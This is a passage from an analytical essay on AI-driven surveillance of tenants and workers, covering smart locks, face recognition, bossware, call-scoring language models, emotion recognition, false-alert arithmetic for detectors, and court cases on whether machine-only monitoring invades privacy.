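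Equity also argues that the tenants agreed. It told them about the devices in a lease addendum, among other ways, and between 70 and 85 per cent of residents in the buildings concerned registered for the app and accepted its terms. Equity Residential's *Equity’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Arbitration & Stay Proceedings* (2026) added in April that the tenants had ticked a box to accept them. The other 15 to 30 per cent of residents didn't register. Some of them may share an apartment with someone who did, but the rest can't see their lock's log.

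Only four households opted out of the installation, according to Equity. Few residents may have known they could refuse, though the company presents the number as a sign that they were content. In April 2023 a tenant in one of the buildings wrote on a residents' message board, "Why can't I opt out?" Equity's handbook forbids tenants to unplug the hub. William Solis, one of the plaintiffs, had lived in his apartment for almost six years when the lock was installed, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Sues San Francisco Landlords over AI-Powered Surveillance in Tenants' Homes*.

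Equity wants the court to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would hear each tenant's claim separately. The judge was due to hear the request on 29 April 2026, and there was no trial date. No ruling seems to be public. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Tenants Union, et al. v. Smart Rent, et al* (2025) lists the case as active, but the page was last updated in January 2026, before Equity filed its motion. If the judge grants the request, there may never be a public ruling on whether a landlord may keep a log of when tenants come and go.

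### Face recognition at the front door

A face recognition system replaces the key fob with a camera. The landlord first stores a face template for each resident, and the software then compares the face of everyone who approaches the door with those templates. This includes visitors, couriers and children, because the software must scan a face to determine whether it belongs to a resident.

In 2025 GAO, the congressional audit office, examined face recognition in a wider audit of rental housing technology. It interviewed ten of the more than 3,300 public housing agencies in the United States, and all ten said the systems had made their buildings safer by keeping out people who were neither residents nor authorised guests, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy risks in using facial recognition in rental housing*. Landlords' associations told GAO that the technology could also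 reduce burglary, drug dealing and illegal subletting. The agencies' view deserves some weight because their staff know the buildings, but they had chosen the systems themselves, and their impression of safety is weaker evidence than a comparison of crime before and after installation.

The same agencies were unsure how to use the technology they had bought. Six of the ten didn't know how to obtain residents' consent properly, five wanted to know how long they could keep images after a tenant moved out, and one asked for advice on accuracy.

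Errors in facial recognition locks can shut residents out of their homes. If 200 residents each come home twice a day and the software wrongly refuses 1% of attempts, there will be four wrongful refusals a day. Spread evenly, these would lock each resident out about once every 50 days, which is annoying but no worse than a fob that sometimes fails. But earlier GAO audits found that commercial systems misidentify women and people of colour more often than white men. A resident whom the software refuses 5% of the time would be locked out about every ten days, perhaps with neighbours watching.

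Federal guidance on these technologies amounts to one short letter, sent in September 2023 by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to the public housing agencies it oversees. The letter told them to "balance security with privacy" without explaining how. The Government Accountability Office recommended that HUD give more specific written directions on permitted uses, consent, data management and accuracy. HUD officials replied that they had no plans to update the letter, citing limited resources and local autonomy. They also argued that full guidance would require a survey of thousands of agencies.

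GAO answered that the risks were already well documented, and I think it has the better argument. HUD doesn't need a survey to tell agencies to delete a former tenant's face template within, say, 30 days. Without such instructions, Concord's housing authority ran sensors for well over a year with no retention policy. GAO's recommendation wouldn't affect private landlords, though, because HUD's letter and any replacement are addressed to public agencies.

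### Camera apps that count guests

Landlords can also get new kinds of data from cameras they already have. *Ring's Little-Known AI Apps Let Landlords Monitor Tenants, Count Guests* (Puri, 2026) describes AI apps that other companies now sell for Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and security cameras. The apps count guests, track workers or flag "house rule violations", and subscriptions cost up to $10 a month. That is close to the monthly fee for one of Concord's ceiling sensors, but the apps require no new hardware or access to the apartment.

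A tenant who welcomed a doorbell camera because someone was stealing parcels cannot tell from the device that it has begun to count her visitors. She wouldn't learn this from notices that read only "cameras in use" either.

A doorway camera can miscount guests, because its software has to detect each person, decide whether they are coming in or going out, and keep a running total. If a guest goes out twice to smoke and the camera misses one of his exits, the total is one too high for the rest of the night. The software could avoid such mistakes by recognising individual faces or clothes, but then it would be identifying the guests as well as counting them. An error of one would matter little to a landlord who only wants to stop parties of 40 people, but it could lead a landlord with a strict guest limit to accuse a tenant wrongly.

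### Screens, keys and mice

Workplace monitoring often starts with the computer. Monitoring software, or bossware, runs in the background and can log which program or website is open and how often the worker presses a key or moves the mouse. It can also take screenshots at intervals. Managers usually see the results as totals or as a timeline of active and idle minutes. A screenshot every ten minutes adds up to 48 in an eight-hour day, or more than 11,000 in a working year of 230 days.

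Some programs only count keystrokes, while others record the characters typed. A manager who sees a count of 3,100 keystrokes between ten and eleven knows that somebody was typing. A record of the characters can include passwords, a message to a doctor, and an angry email to the manager that the worker deleted without sending. Screenshots are less complete but may also capture other people's information, such as a colleague's private message that is open on the screen. A worker who spends half an hour on the phone or reading a contract types almost nothing and can look idle in both kinds of keystroke log.

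Employers can use such data for decisions as serious as layoffs. Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge refused to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director. The employees would still have to prove that the scores existed and that managers relied on them.

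Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells software for surveying staff and customers, told the same publication that this kind of monitoring differs from "listening". He said listening is open, aggregated and does not lead to punishment, whereas monitoring is often secret and has bad consequences for the worker. His example of listening is a company that tells staff it will look for common themes in the questions they type during a quarterly webinar.

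That is a sensible standard for employers, and it would rule out what the Meta employees describe. But the employer has the messages either way, so the standard depends on what it chooses to do with them. Unless somebody removes the names before storing the chat, a manager can look up next year who asked the awkward question. Granger also thinks that combining behavioural data, survey answers and written comments gives a much better prediction of who will perform well or leave than any one of them alone. He may well be right, but that gives employers a reason to keep everything with the names attached.

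### Headsets

Burger King announced in 2026 that it was rolling out Patty, a chatbot in its workers' headsets. Patty tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" and warns when a soda fountain is running low, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). The soda fountain warning is hard to object to because it concerns a machine and saves somebody a trip to check.

To notice a missing "thank you", software that checks cashiers' manners has to turn everything a cashier says into text, or something close to it, and search for the words. The microphone is likely to pick up nearby customers and colleagues too. The employer could keep the audio, a transcript or only a daily tally of polite phrases. A manager can learn roughly how often a cashier said "thank you" from a tally, but could also learn from transcripts who complains about the rota, who is talking about a union, and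 which customers told the cashier about their children.

Call centres have recorded whole calls for some time, and software now grades them. Everyone on those calls knows they are recorded, but two cooks talking over the fryer would probably regard their conversation as private.

### Location trackers and wearables

A location tracker in a van or a phone app logs its position at regular intervals. Employers use these records to plan routes and check that drivers visited customers. The same records can also show a long stop outside a clinic or a lunch break at the union office. If the worker takes the phone home, they also show where she sleeps.

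In warehouses, the tools workers use often track them too. A handheld scanner logs each item a worker scans. At 300 items an hour, scans average 12 seconds apart, so a six-minute gap stands out, and toilet breaks are a common reason for one. Five such gaps in every shift for a month could suggest a pregnancy or a bladder problem, even if the employer never meant to collect health information. Amazon and other large logistics employers in the Inland Empire, a warehouse region east of Los Angeles, increasingly rely on automated monitoring and productivity tracking, according to UC Riverside's *AI Workplace Surveillance*.

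Wearables measure the body. A heart-rate band that warns a worker in a hot plant to rest may save his life, but an employer who reads its log could also learn that he arrived hung over or that his heart rhythm is irregular. If the band warned only him, he would be just as safe and the employer would learn nothing about his health. Employers do need some records, for example to find out which part of the plant is too hot, but they could use readings without names for that.

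### Twenty-five workers in California

*Bossware Comes to California*, which a coalition of research and labour organisations published in October 2026, covers nearly all these devices. It collects first-hand accounts from 25 workers in health care, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation, hospitality and other industries, and names dozens of monitoring products. It concludes that bossware is widespread across industries, especially the kind that collects biometric data, including eye movement, gait and voice characteristics. This summary of the study comes from Lansing (2026), *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, which also includes an interview with Víctor Sánchez, who runs the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, one of the coalition's members.

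Accounts like these are good evidence that a practice exists, since one reliable account from a hospital is enough to show that some hospital does it. They can also show problems that a tick-box survey would miss. For example, Sánchez describes workers who lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to ask about it.

These 25 workers' accounts can't establish how common any of this is. Even if the workers had been chosen at random and 15 had reported biometric monitoring, the true share among Californian workers could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. An even split across the six industries listed above would give about four workers per industry. People who agree to describe their experiences to a labour coalition are also more likely than others to have had a bad one.

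The coalition is also campaigning for new rules in four regions of the state. That gives it a reason to lead with the workers' worst accounts, though the campaign doesn't make those accounts untrue. The larger surveys of workers are better evidence of how common monitoring is.

Interviewing more workers also wouldn't reveal what they don't know. A cashier knows that she wears a headset but usually not whether the company keeps the audio. Sánchez said that secret tracking of workers' emotional states was among the most frightening things the coalition had learned about. Workers can report only what they suspect or later learn about such tracking. Vendors' brochures help a little by describing what a product can do, but they don't show which features a given employer has switched on. The captured message from Phua's lock is stronger evidence than workers' accounts or brochures, because it shows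 what one device in one home sent.

### When work monitoring records the household

When people work at home, their employers' devices can record whoever lives with them. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions in New Jersey since 2018, with good reviews. In August 2026, according to her lawsuit, the company told her it would use Sentinel AI, software that takes a webcam photograph about every three minutes, or roughly 160 in an eight-hour day. Her doctor asked the company to make the monitoring less frequent because it was worsening her anxiety and lupus, an illness that stress can aggravate.

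Tech Times' *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports from the lawsuit that the company gave her three options: accept the monitoring, work at the company's site (a six-hour round trip from her home), or lose her job. Sutherland dismissed her on 8 September. It isn't clear whether the software ever photographed her. She objected before she lost her job, but her doctor wrote as though the monitoring was already making her worse.

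Her claim is about disability rather than privacy. Her lawyers argue that Sutherland broke New Jersey's anti-discrimination law by refusing a reasonable adjustment for her illness. That is probably a better argument for her than a general complaint about cameras, but it would do little to help a healthy colleague with the same webcam.

A webcam on a kitchen table also photographs the kitchen and anyone in it. If the software takes a photograph every three minutes, a child who spends 15 minutes in view will appear in about five. The photographs might also show a husband in his dressing gown or a box of medicine on the shelf behind the worker. The family members don't work for the company, and the software doesn't need their pictures to check whether the worker is there.

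Microphones and screen monitoring can also intrude on people other than the worker. If a call-centre agent works from her bedroom, the recording of her calls may include an argument in the next room. Lansing describes a friend working remotely at Lansing's kitchen table while the friend's boss watched her move between spreadsheets. If the laptop's camera or microphone had been running, the employer would also have been monitoring the home of someone who had nothing to do with the company.

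Employers can keep monitoring staff while photographing fewer of the other people in their homes. They can blur the background, keep no photograph that shows a second face, or check the work itself. The simplest change is to take fewer pictures, as Von Sander-Timinski's doctor asked. At one an hour, or eight a day, a child who came in for 15 minutes would appear in a photograph about one time in four.

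## How software turns recordings into judgements about people

A minute of sound from a living room or a photograph of a worker's kitchen has consequences only when a person or a program turns it into a result such as "too loud" or "away from desk". Landlords and employers mostly use four kinds of software for this: fixed thresholds, trained classifiers, language models that answer a list of questions, and emotion recognition. Each makes different kinds of errors, so a tenant disputing a noise alert needs different evidence from a call-centre agent disputing an empathy score.

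### Fixed thresholds

A threshold rule compares one number with another. Under Concord's ten-minute noise rule, sound levels either trigger an alert or don't. Office software does much the same when it marks a worker as idle after, say, five minutes without a keystroke.

Software almost never errs in comparing a measurement with a limit. Mistakes come from the measurement and from the choice of limit. If the limit is 80 decibels, a sensor that reads two decibels too high records a permitted 79 as 81 every evening. Results can also be odd near the limit. Ten minutes at 81 decibels triggers an alert and three hours at 79 does not, though the three hours would probably bother the neighbours more. Whoever sets the limit can also change what counts as a violation without telling anyone, as Concord's housing authority did when it moved its limit between 75 and 90 decibels.

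Still, a fixed threshold is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone who has the readings and the limit can redo the comparison by hand.

### Trained classifiers

A simple limit on vapours and particles in the air cannot distinguish cigarette smoke from frying or incense, which also release them. Developers instead train a model on readings labelled "smoke" and "no smoke" to find the patterns that separate the two. The model then scores several minutes of readings from a flat by how closely they resemble smoking, and any score above a chosen cut-off triggers an alert.

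Raising the cut-off reduces the number of people wrongly accused of smoking when they have only burned toast, but it also misses more smokers. No cut-off prevents both errors, because some cooking produces the same sensor readings as smoking. The model may also be less accurate in tenants' homes than in testing, for instance if the developer collected most of the examples in well-ventilated rooms.

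Face recognition software at a lobby door scores how closely a face matches a stored template and opens the door if the score reaches a cut-off. It can mistakenly let in a stranger or lock out a resident. The building normally applies the same cut-off to everyone, so if the software gives lower scores to genuine matches among darker-skinned women, it will wrongly lock out more of them. That would fit GAO's earlier findings on who gets misidentified.

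### How a good detector accuses the wrong household

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose a landlord has 300 flats, and on a given day somebody smokes in three of them. The detector catches 90 per cent of smoking and wrongly flags 1 per cent of smoke-free flats each day.

| Flats | Number | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| With a smoker | 3 | 3 × 0.90 = 2.7 |
| Smoke-free | 297 | 297 × 0.01 = 2.97 |

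About half the alerts are therefore wrong, even though the detector classifies almost 99 per cent of the flats correctly. Smoke-free flats outnumber flats where people smoke by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces about as many false alerts as there are correct ones. If people smoked in 100 of the 300 flats, the same detector would send 90 correct alerts a day and only two false ones.

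False alerts add up over a year. A household that never smokes has a 1 per cent chance of a false alert each day. If errors on different days are independent, its chance of getting through a year with no alerts is about 2.6 per cent (0.99 to the power of 365), and its chance of exactly one is about 9.4 per cent. That leaves an 88 per cent chance of two or more, enough for eviction under a policy much like Concord's, with one warning and then eviction. If the same three households do all the smoking, about 260 of the other 297 would have enough false alerts to be evicted within a year.

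A landlord would surely notice that something was wrong before evicting 260 households. A better detector could do harm that is harder to spot. With a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent a day, about 5 per cent of the smoke-free households, or roughly 15, would still get two alerts in a year, and a landlord could easily believe that 15 of the 300 flats had smokers in them.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because the causes of false alerts tend to persist. A tenant may fry fish every Friday, have a faulty sensor, or get a neighbour's smoke through a shared duct. In the last case the smoke is real, but the alert is recorded against the wrong household. If all the false alerts came from 30 such flats, each with a 10 per cent chance of one a day, the landlord would still see about three a day, but only about 10 per cent of the smoke-free households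 would get two or more in a year, instead of 88 per cent. Each of the 30 flats would get about 36 a year, the same number that the detector would record for somebody who smoked every nine days.

A second alert is also weaker evidence when errors have persistent causes. If errors were independent, alerts on two consecutive days would be good grounds for suspicion. Assuming the three smokers smoke every day, the detector would flag an average of 2.4 of them on both days, compared with 0.03 smoke-free households. But if both alerts have the same cause, such as a faulty sensor, the second adds almost no evidence. A policy that simply counts alerts treats both cases alike, and gives two alerts in one week the same weight as two alerts ten months apart.

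### The Co-op's 50 criteria

A language model can judge things that sensor readings don't capture, such as whether an agent on a call explained the next step. Usually, the software transcribes the call, gives the model the transcript with a list of yes-or-no questions, and adds up the answers.

Co-op Legal Services introduced its call-scoring system in about August 2026 for dozens of staff. The software gives managers a pass or fail based on about 50 criteria, which they use to evaluate performance, according to bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The company also uses the data partly to find ways of increasing sales, which could change what the system rewards. Some callers have recently lost a relative, and an agent who ends a call early because they sense that a widow can't take in any more may serve her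 well without making a sale.

The Co-op says the software lets it review every conversation and give staff better support and coaching. Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026) quotes Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, as saying that human judgement and accountability "remain at the heart of every client relationship". Rose said the company had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative reference to it.

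That is some evidence, but the system was only about two months old, and workers who dislike close monitoring may hesitate to complain on the record to the employer who set it up. The criticism is also weakly supported, since it comes from staff who spoke anonymously, and one or two people can't show what dozens of colleagues think.

John Chadfield, an official of the Communication Workers Union, objects to the principle, saying that "Unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers." Whether the Co-op is right that its system makes no decisions depends on what a manager does with a failed call. A manager who listens to the call before speaking to the agent is using the system only to find calls to review, but one with 80 failed calls and no time to listen is in effect letting the score decide.

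### How often language models grade correctly

Two companies that sell call-centre software have tested automated grading on real calls. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work for one of the companies, Observe.AI, gave 18 language models 3,000 transcripts and 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. The models matched human annotators' answers between 66 and 94 per cent of the time, with an average of 82 per cent. Half the annotators' answers were yes and half no, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

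Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. At Dialpad, the other company, *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models, many of them released this year. The best were right about 88 per cent of the time, both on service quality and on whether the agent had taken a required step, such as checking the caller's identity. The models were mostly small or cheap, and the largest ones might do better, but cost matters to a firm that grades every call. Some of the other 12 per cent may also be questions on which two careful people would disagree. Neither study measured how often a supervisor would get the same questions wrong, so they don't show that software is worse than the people it replaces.

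No accuracy figure for the Co-op's system seems to be public. If it judged 88 per cent of criteria correctly, it would make about six mistakes on a call with 50 criteria. If those mistakes fell at random and the pass mark were 43, an invented figure, a flawless call would fail about one time in four. Random mistakes can only lower the score of an agent who did everything right, but they also give a careless agent some undeserved marks, so the best staff would lose the most marks overall.

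Models also tend to choose an answer when none fits. Laskar and colleagues' tests included callers whose requests matched none of the reasons on a list. Of nine "decision models", which pick from fixed options instead of writing text, eight recognised 6 to 27 per cent of these requests. The best models recognised more than 80 per cent. Because of this error, an agent could lose marks for failing to explain a fee on a call that ended before anyone mentioned fees.

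### Differences by name, accent and disability

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant details change a grade. They changed one detail of a call without changing its meaning, and counted how often a model's verdict flipped between yes and no. The table gives averages across the 18 models.

| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same call graded again) | 3.8% |
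| The agent's name, to suggest another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| The agent's name and pronouns, to suggest another gender | 6.8% |
| The agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name plus religious phrases, such as "God bless" | 9.2% |
| The description of the customer, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Name plus words linked to an ethnicity, such as "gracias" | 9.7% |
| Notes from the agent's earlier coaching | 16.4% |

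Names alone made little difference beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, probably because developers have worked hard on such obvious cues. The way an agent talks had more effect. A flip rate doesn't show which agents are disadvantaged, because a verdict can flip in an agent's favour or against her. Mentioning a disability, for example by saying that the agent uses a screen reader, changed the scores for suggested improvements by an average of 3.8 points out of 100, about as much as changing the agent's gender did.

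The largest effect comes from giving the model earlier notes about an agent. If a manager includes last month's note that the agent "needs more empathy", the model is more likely to reach a different verdict on this month's call. This effect is also the easiest to prevent, and employers should leave such notes out. Instructing the models to be fair helped less. It cut the flip rate by one to four percentage points in seven of the eight models tested and raised it slightly in the eighth.

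All of these tests started from a transcript, but a real system must first turn speech into text. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in emotion recognition, cites earlier studies in which speech recognition did worse on Scottish English, non-American accents, African American English and the speech of people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking. An agent on a probate call may lose the mark for offering condolences if the software transcribes "sorry for your loss" as "sorry for your boss".

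Pannini and Benassi report that some British call-centre agents' scores dropped without explanation after the software was introduced. The union representatives they interviewed worried that neurodiverse staff could be at a disadvantage, and many suspected a bias against accents. Accent bias is plausible given the research on speech recognition, but it is unproven here, and a score can also drop because the previous supervisor was lenient. An employer could test for it by comparing the software's scores with a person's grades on the same calls, for agents with different accents.

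Some criteria disadvantage people even when the software applies them correctly. At Multiverse, a British training company, software flags instructors' pauses, filler words and supposed digressions in online lessons, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Now Rating Teachers at a UK Firm on Filler Words* (2026). The company defends the software as a development tool. Instructors who stammer, or who wait for a shy student to answer, would be marked down even if the software counted their pauses accurately.

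### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software assigns a label such as "angry" or "neutral" to a voice, a face or a piece of text, often with a probability. Voice systems use features such as pitch, loudness and pace. A related technique, sentiment analysis, rates the mood of a conversation, and in British call centres these ratings can affect part of an agent's pay.

High published accuracy figures for these systems can mislead. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), a pilot study of real conversations between doctors and patients, reports accuracy above 90 per cent with one method of averaging but warns that this method inflates the result. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, five of whom sound sad, software that never uses the label "sad" would be 95 per cent accurate for that label but miss all five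 sad patients.

Developers often build and test these models on studio recordings of actors performing clear, exaggerated emotions. The clinic study warns that models may then label a distressed patient's flat voice as neutral, because it sounds much like a calm voice. Similarly, an agent on a probate call who lowers her voice for a grieving caller could easily get the same label as an agent who is bored.

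Ordinary feelings also don't fit single labels well. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), a study in which people acted out emotions for the software, 11 participants described blends of feeling without prompting. One participant with acting experience did better than the others on all four emotion labels. That is only one person, but it suggests that agents may get better scores for performing a feeling, whether or not they have it. Accuracy can also vary by group. *CO-VADA* cites a study that found emotion recognition more accurate for women's voices.

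Vendors now offer to read feelings from text as well. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics told *Human Resources Director* that language models can show how strongly staff feel about an issue and what they intend. He gave no figure for how often the models are right. A model may well detect that a message is angry, since the words usually make it plain. It is much harder to infer what the writer intends to do, because "I can't take another week of this" could come from someone about to resign or someone about to go on holiday. An employer who used such guesses to identify staff likely to resign would have little evidence for them. Some laws restrict emotion recognition at work.

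### What a person needs to contest a judgement

A tenant or worker who wants to challenge a result needs the recording, the rule the software applied, its error rate, and a person with the power to overrule it.

An agent needs the original recording to challenge a score, because she can't show from the transcript alone that the software misheard her. The recording must still exist when she complains, which conflicts with the privacy argument for deleting recordings quickly. An employer can meet both needs by keeping calls that led to a failed score until the time for appeal has passed and deleting the rest much sooner.

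The rule behind a noise alert is the limit in force that night, and the rule behind a language model's judgement is the list of questions it was given, along with any instructions. Without the rule, an agent may know that her score fell but not what to do differently, which is what union representatives described to Pannini and Benassi. A trained classifier has no readable rule, but a tenant who can see the smoke score and the cut-off can still test it by frying onions again and checking whether the score passes the cut-off.

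The most useful error rate is the share of alerts that are wrong. In the example of the 300 flats, half the accusations would be false even though the vendor could truthfully advertise a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time. A landlord could measure the share of false alerts by sending a caretaker to the door promptly after each of 50 alerts and recording how often there was smoke. For voice software, the rate should be calculated for people who speak like the person complaining, because an average over all agents can hide a much higher rate for a few.

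The person who reviews the result needs authority, time and some idea of how the software works. Pannini and Benassi found that agents in some call centres can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this is hard to obtain. They also found that many managers barely understand the software. Feelings about the software were less negative where a manager could correct it. The reviewer should probably listen to the call before looking at the score, because people tend to find the fault they have been told to expect.

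The main reason supervisors can't review every failed call is lack of time. If 20 agents take 40 calls each a day and the software marks one in ten as a fail, a supervisor would have 80 calls to review. Listening to them all would take eight hours at six minutes each. Reviewing only the calls that agents dispute is far more manageable, provided that agents aren't penalised for disputing them.

Employers can also use people where the software is weakest. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh and Purwar, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with human judges on calls handled by AI voice agents, and recommends still using people to judge criteria that depend on context. Another option is to send a person the answers the model is least certain about. In the Dialpad tests, three of the decision models were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions when they gave their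 answer a probability of at least 90 per cent. Some mistakes would still get through, because models are sometimes confident and wrong.

Unions have won some of these protections by contract. Some agreements restrict managers from using performance data to discipline workers, and one forbids keyword searches of calls, according to an interview published by the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada. A limit on discipline is especially useful when nobody knows the software's error rate, because it greatly reduces the harm from a wrong score.

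## Whether a watcher that is only a machine still invades privacy

Even with more accurate software and fair appeals, someone else would still hold recordings of tenants and workers. One proposal would remove the recordings too. A landlord would install a microphone in a flat and connect it to an AI that processes everything, sends a message only when the tenant breaks a rule both sides have agreed, and deletes the rest within seconds. An employer could do the same on a packing line. Concord's sensors fell well short of this because they left all their sound readings in the housing authority's account. But the authority's defence that it never looked at the motion data relies on the same idea, that watching does no harm if no person sees the result.

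### The argument that nobody is looking

The case for such a system has four steps:

1. People lose privacy only when another person learns something about them.
2. A machine is not a person.
3. The machine passes on nothing except breaches of the rules.
4. So people who keep the rules lose no privacy.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave a well-known version of the first two steps in a 2005 Washington Post article defending the mass scanning of Americans' communications for signs of terrorism. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*). Computers would search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers. Because a computer is "not a sentient being", he thought this sifting protected privacy by keeping most of the data from human readers. Daniel Solove, a privacy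 scholar, called the argument "quite startling and troublesome" the same day on his blog, TeachPrivacy.

Heather MacDonald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, made much the same argument as Posner about software for checking airline passengers, provided it flagged nobody for a human to investigate. Similarly, according to the blog emptysqua.re, a 1982 Defense Department manual counted data as "collected" only when an analyst read it. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, cited that manual to defend telling the Senate that the National Security Agency did not collect data on millions of Americans.

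In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Bambauer (2024) makes the most careful academic argument that a machine watcher can be less invasive than a human one. Her "filtered dragnet" is software that scans everybody's data but shows police a person's data only when that person has very probably committed a crime, and then only the relevant details. The designers can set the required probability at 50, 80 or 99 per cent. Bambauer thinks this would be more private than ordinary detective work, in which officers question the wrong people and search through drawers. Her serious worry about such systems concerns power rather than privacy.

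Writers on AI forums have suggested a similar arrangement for arms races, in which two rivals would accept an AI auditor that could report only a breach of their agreement and could then be erased. Each rival can inspect the auditor and refuse it, but a tenant who needs the flat can neither inspect nor refuse the landlord's system.

### Dogs at the roadside and at the front door

American courts have already ruled on the drug-sniffing dog, a watcher that reports only one thing. In *Illinois v. Caballes*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2005, a state trooper had stopped a driver for speeding. While he wrote a warning ticket, a second trooper walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, the troopers found marijuana there, and a judge sentenced the driver to 12 years in prison.

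The Court held, six to two, that the sniff did not violate the Fourth Amendment. The majority reasoned that because nobody has a right to possess contraband, a test that reveals only contraband invades no legitimate privacy. The dog smells much else in the car, but its handler learns none of it.

Justice Souter objected in dissent that "the infallible dog" was a legal fiction. One court had accepted a dog as reliable even though it gave false positives between 7 and 38 per cent of the time. After an alert, officers open the boot and see everything in it, whether or not it contains drugs. Souter therefore wanted to treat the sniff as the first step of a search.

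After an unverified tip, police in Miami took a dog to Joelis Jardines's front porch. The dog sat down at the door, its signal for drugs, and the officers used this to get a warrant. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that bringing the dog to the door was itself a search. Justice Scalia wrote that visitors have unspoken permission to walk up, knock, wait briefly and leave, but not to explore the porch for evidence. He left open whether the sniff also invaded privacy. Justice Kagan and two others said it did, comparing the dog to a stranger on the porch with very powerful binoculars. The four dissenters answered that the detective had kept to the ordinary path for a minute or two, and that people can't expect smells to stay indoors.

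Both cases concern police, but their reasoning can be applied to the landlord's machine. The argument in *Caballes*, which looks like the better precedent for the machine, depended on contraband. The justices distinguished an earlier case in which officers had aimed a heat detector at a house, because that device could reveal lawful activity, such as when someone takes a bath. Most of what leases and staff rules forbid is lawful. An alert might disclose that a tenant keeps a cat or that her boyfriend has stayed for a third week, and these facts are still private even if they break the lease.

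*Jardines* is a closer parallel to the ceiling sensor. A tenant who lets the landlord in to repair a tap has not agreed to let him leave a microphone behind.

### What people lose when no person looks

Legal scholars disagree about whether scanning by a machine alone reduces anyone's privacy. Tokson (2011), in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, agrees with Posner that it does not, but uses the point to defend legal protection. American courts have held that people give up their Fourth Amendment interest in information they voluntarily disclose to a third party. Tokson observes that internet users disclose nearly everything to companies' machines, and that they distinguish sharply between this and disclosure to a human being. He argues that information seen only by a machine is still private, so the law should protect it from an official who wants to read it. By the same logic, a caretaker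 who opened the log of a sensor in a flat would invade the tenant's privacy, even if the sensor itself did not.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union rejects Posner's premise. In *Computers vs. Humans*, Stanley (2012) argues that an invasion should be measured by its consequences for the person, whoever or whatever does the watching. Software can deduct a worker's pay for a long break without a manager ever learning of the break. Posner's defenders could say this harm is not a privacy harm, and they may be right, but the worker has still lost the money, and the four-step argument includes no remedy for that.

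A stored recording also leaves people exposed before anyone opens it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the British spy agency GCHQ had collected millions of webcam images of Yahoo users. Schneier's *Surveillance by Algorithm* cites this case to reject the view that only human viewing invades privacy. If a landlord kept a sealed copy of a tenant's diary in his safe, she would surely want it back even if she believed he had never opened it, because he, a burglar or the next owner could still read it.

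Deletion within seconds would answer most of this objection, because no sealed copy would remain and the risk would last only briefly, while the machine was working. But the tenant would have to trust that the deletion had happened unless somebody could check it.

### Machines that can describe what they recorded

The computers Posner had in mind searched for names and numbers, and MacDonald could plausibly say that the computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". That description is out of date. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) explains that governments used to depend on crude, easily avoided word filters and on scarce human labour. Generative AI can now summarise an hour-long meeting in a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic.

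An AI can invade privacy without having feelings or consciousness, because a person can still receive what it reports. If a landlord reads an AI's summary saying that a tenant and her husband argued about money again, he learns what he would have learned by listening at the door.

*AI enables privacy laundering*, a post on the blog neonvagabond.xyz, describes a workplace example from Corridor, a video company. Staff had a rule against recording people without their consent, but they had an AI examine footage recorded without consent and answer questions about it, reasoning that this was better than watching it themselves. The writer thinks the AI was only a middleman, but concedes that specific questions might give the staff a slightly narrower view than the footage would.

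The argument that a machine-only watcher does not invade privacy can apply only to systems with a short, fixed list of possible messages. A device that can report only "smoke" or "no smoke" withholds everything else it detects from the property manager. But an AI that lets the manager type any question about an apartment, as SmartRent's assistant does with live device data, gives the manager much of what access to the raw data would.

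### What people who keep the rules can lose

Even a system that flags few people can expose some who have done nothing wrong. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (Harvard Law Review, 2014) opens with a farmer who is flagged by a program after he buys fertiliser and a large truck and emails an address in Lebanon. An agent reads his bank records, purchases and browsing, and finds that he was asking his uncle's advice about the farm. In a flat, a false alert for smoking could send a caretaker to the door, who finds onions frying but also sees the medicine on the table and whoever is asleep on the sofa. Where few tenants smoke at home, a fair share of the alerts may be false, so such visits may not be rare.

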